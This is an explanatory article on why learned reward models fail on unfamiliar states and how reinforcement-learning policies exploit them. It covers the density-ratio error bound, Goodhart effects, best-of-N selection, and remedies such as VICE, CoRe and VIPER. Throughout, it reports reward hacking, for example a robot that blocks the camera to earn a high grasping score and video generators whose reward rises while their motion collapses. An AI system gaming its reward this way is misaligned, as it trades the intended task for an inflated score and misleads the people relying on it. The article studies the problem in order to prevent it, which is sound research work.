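# Why learned rewards fail on unfamiliar states, and whether conditional-entropy and diversity rewards avoid it

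## How a policy finds the errors in a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot, this may be a camera image), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward. In the textbook case, a person writes the reward by hand, such as one point when a drawer is open and zero otherwise. Much current work on robots and language models instead uses a reward model, a function learned from data that gives a number to a state, to a transition from one state to the next, or to a language model's answer.

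Reward models typically fail in situations their training data leave out. The policy drifts into these situations during training, and the scores there can be wrong and too high. One proposed remedy uses a generative model that produces possible next video frames from recent ones. The agent earns reward when several samples from the model, all continuing the same past, are nearly identical. The rationale is that low diversity among the samples indicates a familiar situation, of the kind an expert would be in. Judging this remedy requires knowing how a policy finds the errors in a reward, which can be explained mostly with arithmetic.

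### Learning a reward, and exploiting it

A hand-written reward requires a way to measure the state. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists sensors that earlier projects installed for this: thermal cameras to track a fluid, motion capture to follow objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. A robot with only a camera needs a vision system before it can apply even the rule about the drawer, and building one by hand is much of the work that learning was supposed to avoid.

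A reward can be learned from videos of an expert, though somebody usually has to steer the robot through the task to make them. Labelling takes less effort. Singh and colleagues trained a network on a modest set of images of success, then had the robot ask a person 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions per run. Their robots learned to drape cloth and shelve books in one to four hours. With language models, the reward is usually learned from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Singh and colleagues thought comparisons would take too much human effort for robots, because an earlier project had used about a thousand of them in simulation alone, and because two failed attempts early in training are hard to rank. Whatever the source, people can label only a small fraction of the tens or hundreds of thousands of states in a run, so the reward for the rest is an extrapolation.

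A state is out of distribution when it is rare or absent in the reward model's training data. If every training image shows a table in daylight, the same table at night is out of distribution, and so is the table with the robot's hand across the lens. Exploitation, also called reward hacking, means that the policy raises the learned reward while doing the intended task no better, or even worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which earned it a high score from the reward model.

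Skalse and colleagues also defined the notion formally. They write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π collects, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises J under one and lowers it under the other. For example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic gives the robot 1 point and the owner 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gives the robot 0 and the owner 2. The robot's reward is therefore higher for the plan that is worse for the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the plans that either clean a room or leave it, even though the reward still omits the kitchen. The definition is slightly narrower than the everyday sense of exploitation, because it excludes a policy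 that raises its score without changing how well the task is done. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same test to learned models of how an environment changes, where one plan can score higher than another in the model but lower in the environment itself.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a learned reward cannot be simpler than the true one and still safe if the agent may use any policy that chooses actions, perhaps at random, based on the current state. If two rewards are unhackable, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all policies identically. J is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward for each times the policy's discounted number of visits to it, so J is linear in those visit counts. If two linear functions do not point the same way, there is a direction in which one rises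 and the other falls, and some policy lies a small step in that direction. The same argument applies when the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under one of the rewards. An exception is guaranteed only when the list of permitted policies is finite.

Skalse and colleagues concede that this is a very strict standard. Their definition counts reversals that would never occur in training. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable reward may therefore never be hacked in practice. The theorem also does not measure the damage, which depends on where the errors lie and how much time the policy spends there.

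### Accurate on average

People usually measure a reward model's accuracy on data like its training data, but the policy's behaviour determines which inputs the model then scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on people's preferences, notes that good prediction on the training distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimized policy produces. In language models, the result can be repetitive or wordy text that scores well but that readers dislike.

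A short inequality makes this exact. Let e(s) be the size of the reward model's error in state s, q(s) the share of the training data that falls in s, and p(s) the share of the policy's time spent in s. Then

Σ p(s) · e(s) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · e(s) ≤ M · Σ q(s) · e(s),

where M is the largest value that p(s)/q(s) takes anywhere. The error under the policy is at most the training error times the largest ratio of policy density to training density.

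Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.01. All of that error could come from a region that holds 2% of the training data, with an error of 0.5 there and none elsewhere (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). A test on held-out data would still show an average error of 0.01, but a policy can spend all its time in that region. If it visits the states there in the same proportions as the data, the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50 and the policy's average error is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the inequality is tight. Outside the data, q(s) is zero, and neither the ratio nor the error has an upper limit. The network's output there is a by-product of its architecture and its fit elsewhere.

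Theorists call this kind of ratio concentrability. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the target policy's share of visits and the dataset's share. It is never below 1, and when it is close to 1 the dataset amounts to expert data. Such a dataset is good for copying the expert. It helps much less when one trains a reward on expert videos and then optimizes it, because the ratio in the inequality belongs to the policy in training, which at first performs poorly and visits states the expert never reaches. That policy's ratio may be infinite even when the demonstrations are flawless and the expert's ratio is 1.

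Regret, the usual measure of the harm done by reward error, is the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the trained policy. If training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, its regret is at most the error under the best policy plus the error under the trained one, because a worse policy can get the highest learned reward only if the model underrates the best policy, overrates the worse one, or both. Suppose the average error of 0.01 comes entirely from 1% of the data, where the model gives a reward of 1 and the true reward is 0, and the model is exact everywhere else. If the best policy has a true reward of 0.9, and the trained policy can reach the bad region and stay there, the regret is 0.9.

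*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri and colleagues, ICML 2025) examines this gap. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite it in *CRITICHACK*, a study of robot policies trained on visual rewards, for the point that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimization. The inequality above shows that in a finite environment, if the training data are fixed and include every state, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But if only the error is fixed, there is always some training distribution that covers part of the environment so thinly that regret can still be high. Even with fixed data, the required error can be very small. If the rarest state holds one ten-thousandth of the data, no policy can push the ratio above 10,000, and guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005. It is hard to imagine a reward model for camera images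 that accurate.

This problem can arise even without noise or a shortage of data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example from decision-making in general rather than reinforcement learning. The decision can be read as a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at a dose just below the maximum, then drops to 0 at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all doses. With the peak at a dose of 0.99, the line's mean squared error is only about 0.003. The analyst would choose the maximum dose, where the line predicts an outcome of 0.995 but the true outcome is 0. As the peak moves closer to the maximum, the mean squared error approaches 0, but the chosen dose and its true outcome stay the same. The data cover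 the region around the maximum, but the decision puts all its weight on a single point there, so the density ratio is again unbounded.

### Why the errors come out too high

The inequality treats errors in both directions alike, but optimization steers the policy towards states whose reward is overestimated. The policy avoids states whose reward is underestimated, so those errors go unnoticed. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this drift for learned values (estimates of total future reward), where a policy trained to seek high values may lean towards actions outside the data whose values are erroneously high.

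Some of the excess appears even where the model is right on average. If 1,000 options have equal true worth and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and variance 1, the option with the highest score is overrated by 3.24 on average. An asymptotic formula in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, gives 3.27. The excess grows slowly with the number of options, to about 4.9 for a million. A network's errors on neighbouring states are far from independent, so the effective number of options is smaller than the number of states, though a training run tries a great many states.

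*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calculates how selecting for a learned reward affects the true reward when the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, each extra point of learned reward brings, on average, a fraction of a point of true reward equal to the true reward's share of the total variance. With equal variances, that fraction is one half. The option with the highest learned reward out of 1,000 then has a learned reward of about 4.6 and a true reward of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the choice were made by true reward. The selected option is still a good one. Under these assumptions, the true reward cannot fall while the learned reward rises. It did fall in the paper's experiments, so either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise contributed.

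A policy may find errors in a learned reward by reaching states where the reward has to extrapolate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two relevant forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. In regressional Goodhart, optimization selects options of a familiar kind whose scores are too high by chance. In extremal Goodhart, it reaches options of an unfamiliar kind, where the old relation between score and worth no longer holds. Extremal Goodhart is harder to see coming because this change can be sharp. More labels on familiar states reduce regressional Goodhart but may do nothing for extremal Goodhart.

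Best-of-N sampling, one of the simplest optimizers, shows both the selection and the density ratio. The method samples N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. This can raise the probability of any particular answer at most N-fold, so the density ratio is at most N. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured the reward model's error on answers before selection and proved that the worst-case regret grows roughly as the square root of N times the root-mean-square error. If that error is 0.05, the product is 0.5 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 400, which is the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. In their test on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the learned reward of the chosen answers stayed high. A small N limits the harm from reward errors but finds few good answers. Huang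 and colleagues also give a more cautious selection method that removes the decline at large N. But they prove that no method can guarantee regret below a certain level, which is higher when the reward model's error is larger or the original language model gives good answers more rarely.

Using a second model to evaluate the option that the first model scored highest doesn't help much either. Bastani and colleagues show that the overestimate remains even when the second model learns from separate data, if both models share a bias, as models of the same family tend to. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with the simulation designed so that no assignment could beat a random one, and the standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%.

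### Novelty, likelihood and spread

Even if the ratio of policy density to data density is what matters, it is hard to measure with camera images, because almost every state is new and counting visits doesn't help. A common substitute is random network distillation (RND), introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has collected so far. The second network's error is low on observations like those it has trained on and high on others, so it serves as a measure of novelty. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the training data mixed zeros with one other digit, and the error on that other digit fell as more examples of it were included. Burda and colleagues used the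 error as an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting novel states. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart. When combined with a learned reward, such a bonus helps the agent explore, but the places it has not visited are often places where the reward model has no data either.

A prediction can fail because the model has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because several outcomes are possible (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data does not fix. An agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation can therefore get stuck watching television static or tossing a coin forever. RND removes the aleatoric part by predicting the output of a fixed random network, because that output is fully determined by the input.

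A generative model also provides log-likelihoods and entropies. The log-likelihood of an event is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which is about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about −4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its events, each given the events before it. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. It is the average negative log-likelihood of the possible outcomes, weighted by the model's probabilities, or −Σ p ln p. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.69, and two outcomes at 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. Conditional entropy is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next observation, given the recent past. Suppose a video model is given frames of a gripper closing on a drawer handle, and it assigns 99% to the drawer sliding open and 1% to the drawer sticking.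 If the drawer sticks, the log-likelihood of that outcome is −4.6. The conditional entropy is 0.06 whether or not the drawer sticks, because it depends only on the past and the model.

A trained model can supply a policy's reward in three ways. A classifier reward is typically the log-probability that a state is a success. Singh and colleagues used this kind, and they warn that a policy can reach images unlike any in the training set that the classifier still labels as successes. A likelihood reward is the log-probability of what the agent did, under a model of how experts behave. The conditional-entropy reward is higher when the model's predictions are less spread out. The density ratio matters for all three, but they fail in different ways. A policy can exploit a classifier reward only in states the classifier gets wrong. A likelihood reward can be high for an event that the model correctly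 predicts is probable but that doesn't help with the task. The conditional-entropy reward depends on whether narrow predictions go together with expert-like behaviour, both in the states the model was trained on and in those the policy can reach.

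## Rewards from classifiers: confident scores far from the training data

A success classifier is a network that estimates the probability that the task is done in a given state. A person supplies examples of success and failure, and training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The usual reward is the logarithm of the network's estimate, log p(success | s), which is close to 0 when the estimate is near 1 and −0.69 when it is one half. Singh and colleagues note that this reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before its first success.

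The cross-entropy has a term for every example and no term for any other state. Suppose the state is a single number s, the distance a robot has pushed a mug, with failures near −1 and successes near +1, where the coaster is. Suppose also that training yields

p(success | s) = sigmoid(2s), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The classifier outputs 0.12 at s = −1 and 0.88 at s = 1, which is a sensible fit. At s = 5 it outputs 0.99995, a higher probability of success than it gives on the coaster, even though no example lies near 5 and that position may well be the floor.

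The examples don't support that number. The function sigmoid(2s + 1 − s²) matches the earlier one at s = −1 and s = +1, so examples at exactly those two points fit both functions equally well, but at s = 5 it gives less than one in a million.

How much the policy gains from pushing the mug off the table depends on how the designer turns the classifier's output into a reward. The log-probability, log p, rises only from −0.13 at s = 1 to almost 0 at s = 5, so a small penalty for movement might be enough to keep the mug on the coaster. Some methods instead use the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), which undoes the sigmoid and leaves 2s. This reward is 2 on the coaster and 10 at s = 5, and it increases without limit as s grows.

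### What holds for large networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in ReLU networks of any size. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, then αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the gaps between the class scores grow linearly with α, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

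The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. Hein and colleagues expect nearly any normally trained network to meet this condition. The theorem does not specify which class receives the high confidence. The mug classifier gives failure a probability near 1 towards −5 and success a probability near 1 towards +5. A larger network may give failure a probability near 1 in most directions, but this does little to protect a reward, because training steers the policy towards whichever directions score well.

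The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues checked how much of the effect remains in images. They scaled up random noise until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident of some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. After they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still received confidence above 95%. The problem was milder on natural images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

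Some architectures do not give confident scores far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, so all scores approach zero far from the data and all classes become equally probable. A success classifier of this kind would give unfamiliar states a probability of one half and therefore a reward of −0.69. A known failure in the mug example gets −2.1, so a policy can still gain reward by moving from familiar failures to unfamiliar states, even when the classifier's predictions there are suitably uncertain.

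### Failures collected from the policy

The training data most obviously lacks examples of failure in the places the policy reaches, so one remedy is to collect them there. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, known as VICE, that runs the policy, retrains the classifier to separate the user's success states from the states the policy has visited, updates the policy on the new reward, and repeats. Adversarial imitation works the same way but uses an expert's whole demonstrations instead of success states. A classifier used this way is called a discriminator.

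Suppose half of the discriminator's examples come from the expert, with density p_E(s), and half from the policy, with density p_π(s). The cross-entropy is lowest when the output at each state equals the expert's share of the examples there:

D*(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_π(s)).

When the reward is the log-odds of D*, it equals log(p_E(s)/p_π(s)). If a state takes up 2% of the expert's time and 8% of the policy's, D* = 0.2 and its reward is log 0.25, or about −1.4. If the robot pushes the mug to s = 5, where there are no success examples, the best output is 0, and the log-odds fall without limit as the classifier approaches it. If the training data are the expert's states, this reward is the negative log of p_π(s)/p_E(s), the density ratio that bounds the error of a fixed reward.

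Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on the same success states and on states visited by a random policy. A simulated four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal finished at an average distance of 2.71 with the fixed classifier and 0.64 with VICE. In a task where a simulated arm pushed a cylinder, the cylinder finished 0.25 from its target with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. Each figure averages five runs. VICE also beat a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it, which left the four-legged robot 1.61 from its goal and the cylinder 0.17 from its target. A policy cannot exploit the true reward, but it learns nothing from it until it first reaches the goal.

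The formula for D* is undefined (0/0) in states that neither the expert nor the policy has visited, and the network's output there is again an extrapolation. Retraining corrects it only after the policy has visited those states and collected the false reward. Retraining also changes the reward during a run, so the same state can have a high reward early and a low one later, and the policy's estimates of future reward become outdated. If the policy ends up matching the expert, D* is one half everywhere, so a discriminator saved to train another policy would give it the same reward in every state. VICE is meant to avoid this last problem by including the policy's action probabilities in the discriminator, so that the part the network learns converges to the probability of success.

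The opposite problem can occur early in training. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MURAL* that the policy's first states are easy to tell from successes, so a well-trained discriminator may draw a sharp boundary anywhere between them and give every state the policy visits a success probability near zero. The rewards then differ too little to guide the policy. Standard ways to soften the boundary, such as weight decay or early stopping, can produce rewards that guide the policy in the wrong direction.

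VICE also needs a lot of data. Fu and colleagues supplied 500 success states for the four-legged robot and 10,000 for the arm. Singh and colleagues say it needs millions of interaction steps, too many for most real robots.

### Questions about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements by asking a person yes-or-no questions. Each question was about the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the previous question. They found that a common rule in active learning, asking about the examples on which the classifier is least certain, worked poorly. A policy exploits false successes, which always have high scores. In the mug example, their rule would ask about s = 5 as soon as the robot got there, while the uncertainty rule would ask about states near s = 0, where the output is one half.

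They tested the rule on a real arm whose only input was an 84-by-84-pixel camera image. They provided 80 pictures of success for each task. The robot made 25 queries while learning to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for putting a book on a shelf, which is less than one query per 200 steps. They also adapted VICE to reuse old experience, so it needs fewer steps. The success rates below come from ten trials of each finished policy.

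| Source of the reward | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with questions | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten trials is a small sample, and a policy that succeeds 75% of the time would score ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The zeros in the first row are harder to attribute to chance. They also agree with the simulations, in which Singh and colleagues trained five policies per method. With the fixed classifier, most runs failed at both opening a door and lifting a ball.

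Asking a person whether an image shows success helps VICE for a different reason than it helps an ordinary classifier. VICE already treats every state the policy visits as a negative, so only a "yes" adds information, by supplying another success image. This matters when there are only 80 such images and the discriminator can overfit to them. However, somebody must be available for the whole run and must judge success from a single image. If the gripper hides the object from the camera, both the person and the classifier could mistake a failure for a success.

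### Scores that allow for ignorance

Li and colleagues instead score a state by fitting the classifier twice, once with the state added to the data as a success and once with it added as a failure. If p₁ is the state's probability of success in the first fit and p₀ its probability of failure in the second, the reward is p₁/(p₁ + p₀). If the state is among many known failures, one extra success label hardly changes the fit, so p₁ and the reward are small. If the state is far from all the data, the classifier can fit either label easily, so both probabilities are near 1 and the reward is near one half.

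When every state has its own independent parameter, the reward has an exact form,

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2),

where N is the number of times the policy has visited the state and G the number of times the state appears among the success examples. A state that nobody has seen gets 1/2. A state that the policy has visited eight times, and that is not among the successes, gets 1/10. The policy therefore earns more for trying something unfamiliar than for repeating a known failure, and the extra pay disappears as visits accumulate. This is an exploration bonus, with the same drawback as RND for a designer who wants the policy to stay where the reward model has data. The formula also implies that a success state the policy has visited as often as it appears in the examples gets exactly 1/2, no more than an unseen state. A neural network softens both effects, because it generalizes from the success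 examples to similar states.

Fitting the classifier twice for every state would take far too long, so Li and colleagues used meta-learning. They trained starting weights from which a single gradient step approximates each fit. In simulated mazes and in tasks with an arm, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand, the resulting policies generally learned faster than VICE, including VICE with an RND bonus. The classifier's input was the simulator's state or the object's position, so the experiments did not test how well the method scores unfamiliar camera images.

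### Penalties and invented failures

A designer can encourage the policy to stay near the data by penalizing it for leaving. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, starting from a measure of progress. It trains a network on expert videos to predict which of two frames comes later, assuming that an expert always moves closer to the goal. For any state s, the network then gives a probability p_R(s) that s is further along than the start. The network learns from frame comparisons rather than success labels, but it can also give high scores far from its training data. In a small maze with 20 demonstrations, p_R was high in places the expert had never visited, and following it greedily did not necessarily lead to the goal.

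Yang and colleagues therefore subtract α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's states and the expert's, which is the average of log(p_π/p_E) over the states the policy visits. Neither density is known, but the log-odds of a discriminator D estimate their ratio, so the reward becomes

log p_R(s) + α [log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))].

This can work because the penalty can outweigh any false progress score. The progress term is −0.69 at the start and can never exceed 0. If α is 1, a state that is a hundred times more common under the policy than under the expert gets a penalty of 4.6. The penalty also applies to good solutions that the expert didn't demonstrate.

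The penalty comes from a discriminator, so it brings back the problems of retraining one. Yang and colleagues report that theirs is sensitive to background changes and that adversarial training is hard to stabilize. Their reward was enough for a real robot arm to learn all six tasks they tried. With a discriminator alone, the arm failed at three of them and left 60% of the objects on the table in a fourth, a sweeping task. Both rewards contained a discriminator, so this comparison supports the progress term but does not measure the effect of the penalty.

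Another option is to create artificial failures. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) do this for a reward that is not a classifier. Their network predicts how much of each feature of states and actions the expert will encounter in the future, with later encounters counting for less. The reward is the length of this vector of predictions, which should be large where experts often go. To lower the reward elsewhere, they add small random noise to the expert's states and actions and train the network to give the altered points a smaller reward, reducing it more the further the noise moved them. When they corrupted whole expert trajectories with noise, the predicted reward fell steeply, but it fell only modestly if the network had been trained without the artificial failures.

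This keeps the reward independent of the policy and requires no new interaction with the environment. But the invented failures lie close to the demonstrations. Around the mug's coaster, they might land at 1.5 or 2, so the reward at 5 would still be an extrapolation. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can still be too high in distant states, and they consider the method better suited to offline learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed dataset and explores little.

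Noise is also a poor substitute for camera images. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about noise images, including the most misleading ones they could find near each noise sample. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on this misleading noise fell from 1.00 to 0.11, but its average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different classes. An unfamiliar view of a kitchen table resembles those photographs more than it resembles noise.

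### The same failure without success labels

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a reward model for generated video. They trained it on pairs of videos, one preferred to the other, using the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives the probability that the first video is better as sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two videos' rewards. Preference labels specify how the videos in the pairs should rank, but like success or failure labels, they don't specify the score of a video unlike any of those, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

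They then froze the reward model and trained a text-to-video generator to score well on it. The generator takes the place of the policy, but it learns by following the reward's gradient directly instead of by trial and error. The reward model scores latents, the compressed and still noisy form of a video inside the generator, which people do not normally inspect. The motion and image quality scores in the table come from VBench, a standard test of video generators.

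| Training step | Reward | Score of generated latents | Score of real latents | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.551 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 0.753 | 0.554 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.781 | 0.540 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The reward rose by 0.106 while the motion score fell by more than half. Generated latents already differed from real ones before training, and the gap roughly doubled over the 1,000 steps. This was the milder version of the experiment, because an extra training term kept the generator close to real videos. Without that term, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

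Different measures can deteriorate in different runs. In another run with a frozen reward, Su and colleagues report that image quality had dropped to 60.01 at step 500, while motion was nearly intact at 67.06. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs also did not reliably predict how many updates it would last before motion collapsed. Of four versions, the most accurate, at 76.4%, lasted longest, at 850 updates, but a version with 71.6% accuracy lasted 290 and one with 68.2% lasted 420.

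To fix this, Su and colleagues keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest output. With retraining alone, the motion score first climbed to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20 as the videos became almost still. Their full method, CoRe, adds low-quality real videos to the comparisons, so that the reward model has to learn more than how to tell real from generated. It also stops pushing the generator towards higher scores once its output scores as high as a matching real video, and it pulls the generated features towards the real ones. At step 600, the motion score was 86.72 in the main results, though the appendix gives 81.9 and 84.7 for the two runs of this kind. Image quality was 64.40, below the original generator's 67.91 and almost the same as after 1,000 steps with the frozen reward.

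## Rewards from likelihood: why the most probable behaviour can be the wrong one

A generative model can be trained on videos of experts performing a task, without examples of failure. It learns to predict the next frame, and training raises the probability of the frames that followed in the videos. The probabilities of all possible next frames must sum to 1, so raising some lowers the rest. A success classifier's probabilities don't have to sum to 1 across states, so it can give every unfamiliar state a probability near 1.

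In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) used a video prediction model to reward the agent with the log-probability of each new frame given the frames before it. They called the method VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards). *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video models for robots, still lists this among the ways to obtain a reward.

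### From videos to a reward

VIPER needs only videos of an expert, without actions or success labels. It works in four steps.

1. A network called a VQ-GAN learns to compress single frames. It turns a 64-by-64-pixel image into a grid of codes, each from a learned list of 1,024. The grid is 8 by 8 for visually simple environments and 16 by 16 for the others, so 12,288 colour values become 64 or 256 codes.
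2. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict the codes of the expert videos one at a time. It predicts each code from the earlier codes in the same frame and from the previous frames.
3. The finished model stays fixed while the agent trains. After each action, the VQ-GAN encodes the new camera frame and the transformer gives a log-probability for each code. The sum of these is the likelihood reward.
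4. VIPER adds an exploration bonus, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy on the total:

reward = ln p(next frame | recent frames) + β · bonus, where β sets the weight of the bonus.

Every code counts equally in the sum, whether it covers the gripper, the wall or a scoreboard. If the model gives each of 64 codes a probability of 0.99, the frame's reward is −0.64. If three of those codes show something unlikely under the model and get 0.001 each, the reward falls to about −21, so a small patch of the image can dominate it.

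### The coin that always lands heads

Without the bonus, the highest total reward goes to the most probable video, which may look nothing like an expert's. Escontrela and colleagues explain this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For 1,000 flips, the log-probability of a particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails is

600 ln 0.6 + 400 ln 0.4 ≈ −673,

and the log-probability of 1,000 heads is

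1,000 ln 0.6 ≈ −511.

The second sequence is more probable by a factor of about 10^70. Its probability is still only about 10^−222, so it will never occur in practice. Mixed sequences occur because there are so many of them. About 5 × 10^290 sequences have exactly 600 heads, with a combined probability of 2.6%. The number of heads falls between 570 and 630 about 95% of the time.

In information theory, a sequence is typical if its average negative log-probability per element is close to the entropy. The coin's entropy is 0.673 per flip, which is exactly the average for 600 heads and 400 tails. The average for all heads is 0.511, so that sequence is too probable to be typical. But an agent that could choose how the coin lands, and was rewarded with the log-probability of each flip, would choose heads every time, because the reward is −0.51 for heads and −0.92 for tails.

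VIPER's bonus comes from a different objective, which is to make the agent's videos follow the same distribution as the expert's. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent produces video x, and p(x) the probability the model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero only when they are identical, and it splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] = −Σ q(x) ln p(x) − H(q),

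where H(q) is the entropy of the agent's videos. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the average log-likelihood plus the entropy. Taken frame by frame, this is the likelihood reward plus a term for how varied the agent's next frame is, given the past.

With the coin, an agent that always picks heads gets −0.511 per flip from the likelihood and nothing from the entropy. An agent that picks heads 60% of the time gets −0.673 from the likelihood and 0.673 from the entropy, for a total of 0, the highest possible. If the entropy counts half as much, the best share of heads rises to 69%, and as its weight approaches zero, the share approaches 100%.

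VIPER replaces this entropy with a bonus from either RND or Plan2Explore, which rewards the agent for reaching states where several predictive models disagree. Both bonuses encourage varied experience, but neither equals the entropy in the formula. The derivation is a good reason to include some bonus, but it doesn't determine β or guarantee that the agent will match the expert.

### Results on 28 tasks

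Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on three sets of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite contains movement problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, and RLBench contains tasks for a robot arm. The agents saw only camera images and received no task reward. The last column compares these agents with agents trained on the true reward.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert videos per task | VIPER compared with the true reward |
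|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 15 | Best 50 of 1,000 episodes | Slightly worse |
| Atari games | 7 | Best 100 of 1,000 episodes | Close |
| RLBench | 6 | 100 from a motion planner | Better |

In the Control Suite, VIPER came close to the agents with the true reward, a good result given that those agents also had the simulator's full state and frequent feedback. RLBench gives very sparse rewards after long sequences of actions, and Escontrela and colleagues attribute VIPER's advantage there to its feedback at every step.

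VIPER also beat Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which uses a discriminator to reward the agent, on the Control Suite and Atari. In the Control Suite, AMP did much worse when its discriminator was trained on expert videos of all the tasks instead of one, possibly because the discriminator learned to classify every frame of the current task as fake. VIPER used one video model for the whole suite. Each result comes from three runs per task, and Escontrela and colleagues stopped AMP's Control Suite runs early because of poor performance.

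In another experiment, the video model learned from 23 tasks on one type of robot arm and 30 on another, with 20 tasks in common. One of the arms then learned, using the model's reward, a task that the training videos showed only the other arm doing. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one combination of arm and task. A likelihood reward can also give low scores to expert videos that differ from its training data.

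On the first two benchmarks, the expert videos came from agents trained on the true reward, so someone had to supply that reward first. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that expert videos from the agent's own environment are not readily available in the real world.

They also checked the reward directly. It was higher for expert trajectories than for random ones, and its total correlated with the true return over 40 trajectories. This is a fairly easy test, because a policy searching for reward behaves neither like an expert nor at random. For example, an arm that stood still scored well.

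### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

The coin's probabilities are known exactly, but a video model has to learn its probabilities from data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether learned likelihoods are at least lower on unfamiliar images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for any image, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of house numbers in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

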